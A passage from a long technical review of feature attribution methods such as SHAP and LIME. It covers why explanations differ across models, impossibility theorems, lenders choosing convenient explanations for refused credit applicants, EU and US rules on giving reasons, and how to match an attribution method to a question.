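The differences can still matter. On the Adult data, the main features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a tree-based model, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. Among 200 people who got the same prediction from both models, at least one of the top three features differed for 199. An auditor who saw only the logistic regression's attributions would probably ask about sex discrimination, while one who saw only XGBoost's might not.

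Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause of the disagreement, and reports a further experiment with neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
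| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Model type clearly matters for the first two rows. But two neural networks differed almost as much from each other as from models of another type, so model type cannot be the whole explanation.

A control experiment may add little to the case for model type. With the same training data, XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. A perfect correlation with no variation suggests that changing the seed did not change the model. If so, the control compared a model with itself and does not measure how much retraining normally matters.

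The study also used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so comparing the two types meant changing the explanation software as well as the model. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both types on five datasets, the gap between same-type and mixed pairs fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear surrogate, which makes all models look more alike. Using the same software for both types could also have narrowed the gap, and a rerun with KernelSHAP for every model would help separate the two effects.

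Models don't always disagree this much. Pratama and Tseng compared the SHAP rankings of the five models in their credit-risk system, four tree-based and one a neural network. On average, pairs of models shared 8.6 of their top ten columns, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78, so changing the model mattered less than switching from SHAP to LIME. However, these rankings are averaged over many applicants, which can hide differences in individual cases.

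Thackshanaramana suggests taking several models that assign a case to the same class and averaging the correlations between their attributions for it. With four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time when this average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Users can treat a low average as a warning that another reasonable model would produce a different explanation. A high average is less informative because all the models could agree on a misleading attribution.

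Similar attributions can be misleading too. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and it classified 96% of test cases correctly. They trained another on randomly assigned labels, and it got only 36% right. The SHAP values of the two models were hard to tell apart by eye.

SHAP could still have described both functions correctly, since a model trained on noise also has contributions that add up to its output. Scaling the bars to the same total removed any difference in their overall size. Another likely reason is that several of the measurements, such as a nucleus's radius, perimeter and area, are almost interchangeable. Linear regression often gives such features large weights of opposite sign, whatever the labels are. A plausible-looking chart is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything useful.

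### Is a stable ranking impossible when features are correlated?

If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, claim that no ranking of features can then have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
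- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness property of attributions.

The theorem concerns global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value, rather than importance for one prediction. Its proof assumes that one possible model gives income more importance than years employed, and that a second does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income comes first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put years employed first for the second model, which is a contradiction.

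The proof is correct, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two models order the features differently. The important question is when this happens. It happens with the copied feature in the previous section, where marginal Shapley values put the two features in opposite orders for f = x1 and f = x2. Conditional Shapley values are the same for both models, so this pair causes no contradiction for them.

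Caraker and colleagues argue that opposite orders are inevitable whenever features are correlated and the training procedure is random and has no built-in preference for either feature. As printed, the claim is too broad. Suppose the outcome is exactly 2x1 + x2, where the two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. A linear regression fitted to random samples always gives them weights of 2 and 1, so x1 always ranks first. The argument also requires the two features to be interchangeable, with the same relationship to the outcome. Caraker and colleagues describe another step, that the two importances are almost never exactly equal, as informal.

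Caraker and colleagues stress that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified 305 of the theorems in their preprint. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions are true of real training procedures. One of the formulas predicts that when two interchangeable features have a correlation of 0.9, boosted trees will split on the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as on the other. In the preprint's experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues accept that such predictions give only the order of magnitude.

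Retraining a model can change how its features rank, though it is unclear how common this is. In one study's experiments on breast-cancer data, the order of two strongly correlated features differed between retrained models 48% of the time, close to a coin flip. The study also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains at least 25 models with different random seeds and averages the importance of each feature across them. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal importance and are ranked as tied. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features are useful for predicting an outcome, because the answer shouldn't depend on a random seed. A refused applicant needs an explanation that is faithful to the model that scored her more than one that is stable across retrained models. An average over 25 other models could assign importance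 to a feature that her model never used.

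## Can such explanations help someone contest a decision?

An applicant who is refused a loan usually gets her explanation from the lender. If several attributions are defensible, the lender can send the one hardest to challenge. Bordt and colleagues therefore conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for contesting decisions. Their argument is strong as long as the lender can freely choose the method and the comparison, but rules can narrow that choice. EU and US law both give people a right to reasons, though neither prescribes a particular attribution method.

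### When the provider and the recipient want different things

The argument, which combines computer science, law and philosophy, has four premises:

1. The lender and the applicant have opposing interests.
2. An explanation helps the applicant only if it is true.
3. A complicated black-box function has no single true reason for its output.
4. The lender can therefore choose among several defensible explanations, and has no incentive to choose one that exposes a weakness.

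Bordt and colleagues call a setting adversarial if the interests of the explanation's provider and recipient conflict, as they do over loans, job applications and bail. The provider expects the recipient to use the explanation against it. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when developers debug a model or a company works with doctors on software that detects skin cancer. Many real cases are mixed. A lender that turned away a good customer because of a typing error also wants to find the error, but it has little interest in helping her prove discrimination.

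Explanations need to be true because people act on them. An applicant who challenges the wrong reason will probably lose, and one who wrongly believes her income was too low may wait for a pay rise that makes no difference. Trust also depends on truth. We trust experts who have explained themselves well many times, partly because a bad explanation would damage their reputation. A loan refusal is often a single exchange, so the lender risks less damage to its reputation by explaining it poorly.

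The third premise depends on how credit for interactions between features is divided, and there is no mathematically correct way to divide it. Even if there were, the explanation could miss the real cause, because it can only include features that are in the data. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a disease caused by smoking. If the data includes age but not smoking, age may appear in the explanation instead.

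With the loan formula, 2 × income + 1 × years employed, the lender can change how much years employed seems to matter by choosing whom to compare a refused applicant with. Suppose the applicant believes that counting years employed is unfair to people who took time off to raise children. If the lender compares her with C, who got a loan, her income contributes −4 and her years employed −3. If it compares her with D, who also got one, her income contributes 0 and her years employed −5.

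If the lender chooses C, income becomes the main reason, which draws attention away from the rule she would want to challenge. The arithmetic is correct and C is a real customer, so nobody could call the explanation false. Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but this problem can arise even when they don't.

The third premise should not be overstated, however, because both results are true of the formula, provided that the lender names the comparison. The applicant's problem is that someone with opposing interests chose which result she would see. That choice is most misleading if the letter says only "your income was the main reason" without saying whom she was compared with.

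### Would a prescribed method remove the choice?

Even without rules, the lender can't justify every possible attribution, but it can justify a wider range when interactions are large or when it can also choose the baseline.

A regulator could remove most of a lender's freedom to choose among explanations by prescribing the method, the output to explain and the reference dataset. An exact calculation would then have only one correct result for a given model and applicant, so an examiner could repeat it and catch a lender that reported something else. Accounting rules work similarly: nobody can measure exactly how much value a delivery van lost this year, but a company that must write it off in equal parts over five years can't pick a convenient figure.

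Bordt and colleagues point out that the attribution would still depend on the model, and that an examiner could hardly prove that one reasonable network design was improper and another was not. This is a real limit, but choosing a model gives the lender much less control than choosing a comparison for each letter, because the lender has to use one model for all its applicants. A model that produces a convenient explanation for one applicant may produce an awkward one for another.

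The regulator would also have to prescribe a sensible comparison, since comparing women only with other women can hide the reason they score lower than men. Alternatively, the applicant could choose the comparison. She could then ask for D and see that her time in the job accounts for the whole difference.

A prescribed method would make attributions checkable, but a checkable attribution alone doesn't give someone grounds to challenge a decision. Bordt and colleagues quote the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that data protection law requires a justification of the decision more than an explanation of how it was made. From an attribution of −3 to years employed, the applicant can learn that the feature counted against her, but not whether the lender has a good reason to count it, such as evidence that people with longer employment repay more often. She needs the attribution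 to identify what to challenge, but she also needs other evidence for the challenge to succeed.

### Should an examiner ignore the explanations?

An applicant could ask a regulator or an independent expert to check the lender's explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that such a check would make the explanation redundant. To find out whether the explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs, and with that access she can test the model directly.

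For example, she could submit thousands of realistic applications and compare approval rates between men and women. She could also change one field at a time and count how many decisions change. She would use her own reference dataset, so the lender could not steer her towards a harmless comparison. If she also had the source code and training data, she could check whether the lender had implemented its explanation method properly, retrain the model and generate other explanations. But she still could not establish which of two reasonable explanations was correct.

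This argument is convincing for discrimination, which is usually a pattern across many decisions. A single applicant's attribution is a poor way to find such a pattern, especially if the lender produced it. However, Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's own tests might resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs and runs them herself. They object to relying on the lender's explanations, so an examiner could still use SHAP with a reference dataset of her choice.

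The explanation also remains relevant if the law requires the lender to give accurate reasons. An examiner checking whether the lender complied has to look at what it told people, because testing the model directly isn't enough.

The examiner also cannot learn everything from queries. One common fairness test, equal opportunity, compares groups' approval rates among people who would repay. The examiner cannot tell from the model's outputs who would have repaid, and a refused applicant has no repayment record with this lender. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can learn from queries alone, and warn that even full access to the code may help little without enough staff and money.

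The redundancy argument does not apply to an applicant who cannot query the model. She knows only her own data, the decision and the explanation, so the explanation may be most of what she has to go on. It can still help her in ways that don't depend on how the method divides credit among features. If the explanation lists one year in her job and she has worked there for eleven, she can have the record corrected. If it names a factor that the lender may not use, she can complain to a regulator. Applicants could also pool their explanations and look for contradictions, which Bordt and colleagues mention as a more limited form of query access.

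A selective explanation can most easily mislead the person contesting the decision, because she can't compute the alternative explanations. She can sometimes show that an explanation is wrong, but a plausible one gives her little evidence that the decision was right.

### The limits of the criticism, and readable models

Bordt and colleagues confine their criticism to adversarial settings. They consider post-hoc explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where people can try several methods and learn from the differences. A developer who sees LIME highlight a meaningless word can remove it and test the model again, and has no reason to hide the result.

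They suggest readable models as an alternative in adversarial settings. They expect such models and their explanations to be more robust and harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in such settings. They also warn that requiring people to use only simple models might hold back innovation.

The loan formula supports their expectation, but for a reason they do not give. An applicant who has the formula can make any comparison herself and directly question the weight on years employed, so the lender no longer chooses the explanation. This works only if the formula is short enough to follow and the lender discloses it, which many lenders would probably refuse to do, citing trade secrecy.

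### EU law since 2022

When Bordt and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether EU law gave people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and to contest such decisions. It mentioned a right to an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage without the legal force of the articles. Bordt and colleagues expected the EU Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

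The court ruled on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good. She could see without access to the model that the refusal was inconsistent with her score, but she could not tell from this what had gone wrong.

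According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the explanation must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims trade secrecy, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

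The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with £5,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Unlike a feature's share of the credit for a result, it is either true or false for a given model. But the company can still choose which counterfactual to give, since one more year in the job would also have got the applicant the loan. On a public German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

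A lender that buys its scores from another company may still have these duties. Under the court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The EU's AI Act has also changed since 2022. The draft that Bordt and colleagues analysed required transparency mainly towards the organisations that use an AI system, and gave the people the system assessed no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final Act gives them that right. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

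The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, so its main use may be for decisions with too much human involvement to fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this restriction is likely to limit the article's practical effect.

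It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this wording it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and for Annex III systems they apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk, and so Article 86 does not cover any of them.

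Under the same regulation, if a high-risk system was already on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that keeps an old credit model unchanged could therefore argue that Article 86 never applies to it, although the GDPR still does.

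The GDPR, the court's ruling and Article 86 require an explanation that people can understand and use, which excludes a bare score or an unreadable formula. They do not prescribe an attribution method, a baseline or a reference dataset, so the lender is free to choose between the comparisons with C and D.

### US rules on credit refusals

US law deals with the choice of comparison more directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

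Under the official commentary on Regulation B, as it stood in 2025, the reasons given for a scored decision must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and must include every principal reason. Conditional Shapley values are risky under this rule because they can attribute part of a score to a feature the model ignores. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of employment" without saying that hers was too short.

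The commentary describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders may use other methods if they produce substantially similar results.

For the loan formula, each method amounts to weight × (value − average), with a different reference dataset. Suppose an applicant earns £20,000 and has three years in her job, which gives her a score of 7 when she needs 8:

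| Reference dataset | Average income | Average years employed | Contribution of income | Contribution of years employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Applicants who scored 8 or 9 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Her income is the main reason in the first comparison and not a reason in the second. The lender may use either comparison, so even rules this specific leave it some choice.

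The two methods also assume that each factor has its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. In a model with interactions, the points for one factor depend on the values of others. A lender that uses such a model must choose an attribution method before it has any points to compare, and the commentary's two averages do not determine how that method should divide an interaction's effect among the factors.

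## What may be inferred from an attribution, and how should a method be chosen?

Suppose a lender's model has a single feature, x, the share of an applicant's credit limit that is in use. The baseline is x = 0, and this applicant has used the whole limit, so x = 1. In a straight model, the score is f = x. In a peaked model, the score rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1, because the lender likes moderate borrowing and dislikes heavy borrowing.

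Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But if she pays off half her debt, her score falls to 0.5 under the straight model and rises to 2 under the peaked one. The attribution correctly measures how far her score is from the baseline score, but it doesn't show which way her score would move if she changed her debt.

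Models can also behave identically near the applicant but get different attributions. Suppose the score falls in a straight line from 5 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.8, then equals x from there upwards. The attribution is 1 − 5 = −4, although the score rises with x near the applicant, just as in the straight model. An attribution of zero also doesn't mean that the score is flat near the applicant. If the score rises from 0 to a peak and returns to 0 at x = 1, the attribution is 0 even though the score is falling steeply there.

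### Telling two models apart

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this example into a general theorem. It treats the reader of an attribution as carrying out a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with the feature near the explained input, and the alternative that it falls. The reader must choose between them using only the attribution, and may randomize the choice.

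Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the reader's rule is. Specificity is the probability of answering "rising" when the score rises, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "falling" when it falls, each taken in the worst case over all models that fit the description. A reader who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both. One who always answers "falling" gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two add up to 1 for any reader who ignores the attribution.

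In the credit example, the reader sees an attribution of 1 and answers "falling" with some probability p. This answer is right for the peaked model and wrong for the straight one. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum cannot exceed 1, whatever rule the reader follows.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same limit for any two kinds of local behaviour and any attribution method that is complete and linear, under two conditions:

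- The feature can vary continuously around the explained input, and some of the reference values lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The possible models include those that behave in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size with the common ReLU activation meet this condition, because they can represent any function made of straight pieces.

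The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input and changes the slope of a linear piece elsewhere until the attribution reaches the desired value, as in the example with −4. For several features, it sums one such function per feature.

In the theorem's counterexamples, every complete and linear method gives the same attribution, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients can agree perfectly and still leave the reader to guess how the model behaves. Later summaries sometimes misread the theorem as a result about disagreement. Sarpong and Commey, for example, cite it as proof that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable.

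### Which methods does the theorem cover?

An attribution method is "linear" here if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and marginal Shapley all meet this condition.

Conditional Shapley values do not meet this condition when features are dependent, because they can then give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional values but leave the proof to future work. The credit example still applies to conditional values, since they equal marginal values when a model has only one feature.

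The theorem does not cover plain slopes or LIME because they are not complete. In the credit example, the models' slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −2, so slopes distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that slopes identify whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. However, their proposition fixes one size of change for a whole class of models, which is too strong if the class is rich. A function can be flat at the explained input and start to rise just beyond it, so how small the change must be depends on the model.

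Slopes are unreliable for predicting the effects of larger changes. At x = 1, the peaked model's slope is −2, so extending it back to x = 0 predicts a score of 3, but the actual score is 0. A decision tree's slope is zero almost everywhere, even if £1,000 more income would reverse the decision. LIME can cover larger changes than a slope, but it averages the model's behaviour over altered copies of the input. A wide kernel can therefore hide a change of direction close to the input, and a narrow one can miss what happens further away.

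A worst case over all possible models could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a simple class of models, f = axⁿ − x. They draw a from a standard normal distribution and explain the input x = 1. They find that when the average of xⁿ over the reference values is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs in at least a quarter of models.

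For example, let n = 2 and let the reference value be −0.8 or +0.8 with equal probability. The attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. But the proof omits the average of the reference values, so it is correct only if that average is zero. If the reference value is always +0.8, the stated condition still holds, but the signs differ only about 2% of the time. How often the sign is misleading therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

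### The experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained neural networks on five tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset with different random seeds. The average accuracy was between 80% and 100% on the seven classification tasks. For each network, they explained 20 test cases and used the attributions to answer two questions:

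- Recourse: does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it? The test answers yes if the attribution is above a threshold.
- Spurious features: does the output react strongly to the feature? The test answers yes if the size of the attribution is above a threshold.

They found the true answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and running the network on 20 altered copies. Ranges from 1% to 50% gave similar results. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted sensitivity against the false alarm rate, without reducing the curves to summary scores.

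SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Slopes, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but not in many other cases. On images, every method was close to guessing.

These results are strong evidence against the common practice of reading a high SHAP value as a sign that the output rises with the feature, but weaker evidence against SHAP values in general. The recourse test relies on this reading, which fails even for the linear loan formula. Applicant A, who was refused, has an attribution of −3 for years employed, although another year would raise her score.

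The same point probably explains part of why Integrated Gradients tended to do better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was each feature's average (zero after rescaling). No value can be below the minimum, so with that baseline, a linear model's attribution for a feature is either zero or has the same sign as the slope.

The version of LIME in these experiments also differs from the default code for tables, because it sampled copies close to the explained input and fitted the measured values directly, without dividing features into ranges. Its better results therefore don't apply to default LIME, which gave A a coefficient of −4 for years employed. On images, the SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels while the tests concerned single pixels, so SHAP may have performed worse than it would have with an exact calculation.

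### What else does the reader know about the model?

Someone who already knows what kind of function the model is can learn much more from an attribution. If the lender tells A that the formula is linear and that she is three years below the average, she can divide her attribution of −3 for years employed by −3 to recover its weight of 1. She can't recover the weight for income, because her income is exactly average and its attribution would be zero whatever the weight.

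Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this dependence precise. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the reader knows, and narrow the set to those that match the prediction. They then narrow it again to those that also match the explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second narrowing lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

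Slopes are informative about a linear function because, together with the prediction, they determine the whole function. If the function may also wiggle very slightly around a straight line, the slope at one point could belong to a wiggle, so it is no longer informative about the rest of the function. Marginal SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are informative about trees with only a few levels. This result complements the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose second condition excludes trees because tree outputs change in steps.

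Günther and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how simple or stable a model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. This would help, but their conclusion that explanations of complex models otherwise provide no tangible information is too broad. They measure knowledge of the whole function, while a reader may only want to know whether the model uses a particular feature. If the exact marginal Shapley value of a feature is not zero, the model must use that feature, however complicated the model is. A model may also use a feature whose value is zero, as the formula does with A's income.

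### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a different way to choose. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the black box near the explained input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. Five of them are:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function has to match |
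|---|---|---|
| LIME | Copies with features switched on or off, weighted by distance | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with features switched on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with small random changes to every feature | Slopes |
| Plain slopes | The same, as the changes shrink to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies scaled down towards a baseline of zero | Slopes |

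On this view, methods disagree because they approximate the model in different places or by different standards. Han and colleagues also prove that if no linear function fits the model everywhere, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood must fit another badly, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. For example, any straight line is off from the peaked credit model by at least 0.75 somewhere between 0 and 1. The line 3 − 2x fits the model perfectly from 0.5 to 1 but is off by 3 at x = 0.

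This theorem guarantees a failure somewhere, possibly far from the input being explained. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is more damaging for the methods it covers because it concerns the neighbourhood of that input.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among the eight methods by checking whether they return the model's own weights when the black box is linear. For continuous features, plain slopes and SmoothGrad pass this test, while LIME with on/off features, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend slope-based methods for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for features that take only the values 0 and 1. They consider none of the eight suitable for discrete features with more than two values.

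Like the OpenXAI benchmark, this principle takes a linear model's weights as the right answer. The recommendation therefore suits readers who want to know the effect of small changes, but not everyone with continuous data.

An experiment by Han and colleagues supports this more modest reading. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization data and tested which methods best identified its unimportant features. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and slope × input did best. When they added small random changes instead, plain slopes and SmoothGrad did best. Because the ranking depended on how they changed the features, a benchmark is useful only if it changes features in the way the user cares about.

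### Matching the question to a quantity

It is therefore better to start from the question than from a method. For the four loan applicants, whose average is an income of 3 and four years employed, different questions about A lead to different calculations:

| Question | Quantity | Answer for A |
|---|---|---|
| What would a small change do? | The slope, or the output after the change | £5,000 more income raises her score from 7 to 8 |
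| Why did she score less than C? | Baseline Shapley, with C as the baseline | Income −4, years employed −3 |
| Why did she score less than average? | Marginal Shapley | Income 0, years employed −3 |
| Does the model use a forbidden feature? | The outputs when only that feature changes, for many applicants | One more year employed raises her score by 1, so the model uses it |
| What does her income reveal about her score? | The average score of people with her income | 9.5 instead of 10 |

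Only the comparisons with C and with the average divide a difference among features, so only they would need a rule for interactions in a more complicated model.

A tester who wants to find out whether the model uses a forbidden feature should change that feature for many applicants, since the model may use it only for some of them. Conditional Shapley values are unsuitable for this test because they measure how much information a feature carries about the prediction, not whether the model uses it. Even for measuring that information, averaging the predictions among cases with the same feature value is often simpler.

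### Querying the model directly

Several of these answers don't require an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then running the model on inputs that settle it. In the credit example, a single extra query at x = 0.9 is enough to tell the two models apart, because the straight model returns 0.9 and the peaked model returns 1.2.

To rule out any response within a range, the tester also needs a limit on how steep the model can be, because otherwise the output could spike between two queries. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and the tester wants to detect any rise of 0.01 from zero as the feature increases by up to 0.05. Three evenly spaced queries are enough, because they can be placed so that every point in the range is within about 0.0083 of a query. A rise of 0.01 anywhere would then make the output at the nearest query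 positive.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries would find such a response over 90% of the time. This is too optimistic for the worst case, because their formula assumes that the response extends equally far in every direction, and a response in a corner of the range occupies only about a thousandth of that volume. It is safer to query every combination of three evenly spaced values per feature, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries and would find every response of this size.

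Direct queries also need access to the model, and they cannot settle how to divide an interaction.

### What should a report of an attribution include?

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For A's marginal Shapley values, a completed version could be this short:

| Item | Entry for A |
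|---|---|
| Model and output | 2 × income + years employed; the score, not the decision |
| Features and display | Income in tens of thousands of pounds, years employed; signed values |
| Baseline or reference dataset | Applicants A to D |
| Meaning of absence | Drawn from the reference dataset regardless of known features |
| Path, feature sets or sampling | All sets of features |
| Axioms satisfied | The four Shapley axioms; an ignored feature gets zero |
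| Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact calculation, no sampling |
| Sanity check | Swapping the model's two weights changes (0, −3) to (0, −6) |
| Faithfulness or stability | Setting years employed to the average raises the score by 3, as attributed |
| Known problems | Features slightly correlated; conditional values would be (−0.25, −2.75) |

The sanity check tests whether the attribution depends on what the model has learned. An attribution that stayed the same when the weights changed could hardly explain this model. For LIME, the entries would also have to include the kernel width, the ranges and the number of samples.

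With these entries, another researcher could reproduce the numbers and see which comparison they describe. But the checklist has no item for what the author wants to infer, so someone could complete all ten items correctly and still conclude from −3 that A should have spent less time in her job. An eleventh item, stating the question and why this quantity answers it, would address that mistake more directly.

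### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

A common defence of SHAP and LIME is that they can be useful without proving anything, by suggesting hypotheses that other methods can then test. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues defend this use in their preprint *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024, since revised), and warn against treating the explanations as evidence about the world.

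In a review of 181 business studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, about 42.5% of the studies treated the explanations as evidence of relationships in the data, not only in the model. One study, for example, took SHAP values for smartphone features as an indication of what customers prefer. Another recommended machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard form of linear regression.

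Wang and colleagues simulated data in which they knew how each feature affected the outcome. They trained models on it and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of each effect and the ranking of features by importance. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong, even for models that predicted accurately. Of the data's characteristics, correlation between features contributed most to these failures. Equally accurate models could also have different explanations.

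When equally accurate models had similar explanations, those explanations tended to be closer to the truth, especially about which features mattered most. Researchers can check for this agreement on real data, where they don't know the true effects, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the explanations are correct.

This supports using attributions for exploration, but only indirectly, because the simulations measured how often explanations matched the truth, not whether researchers with SHAP or LIME find more true hypotheses than researchers without them. The kind of hypothesis also matters. SHAP values were a poor guide to local reactions in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, but a good guide in the LendingClub experiment, which moved features to their averages.

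Developers can test a hypothesis about the model by querying it, but a hypothesis about the world, such as that people with longer employment are more likely to repay, needs evidence from outside the model. To test that one, the lender would have to compare repayment among borrowers who differ in length of employment but are otherwise similar.
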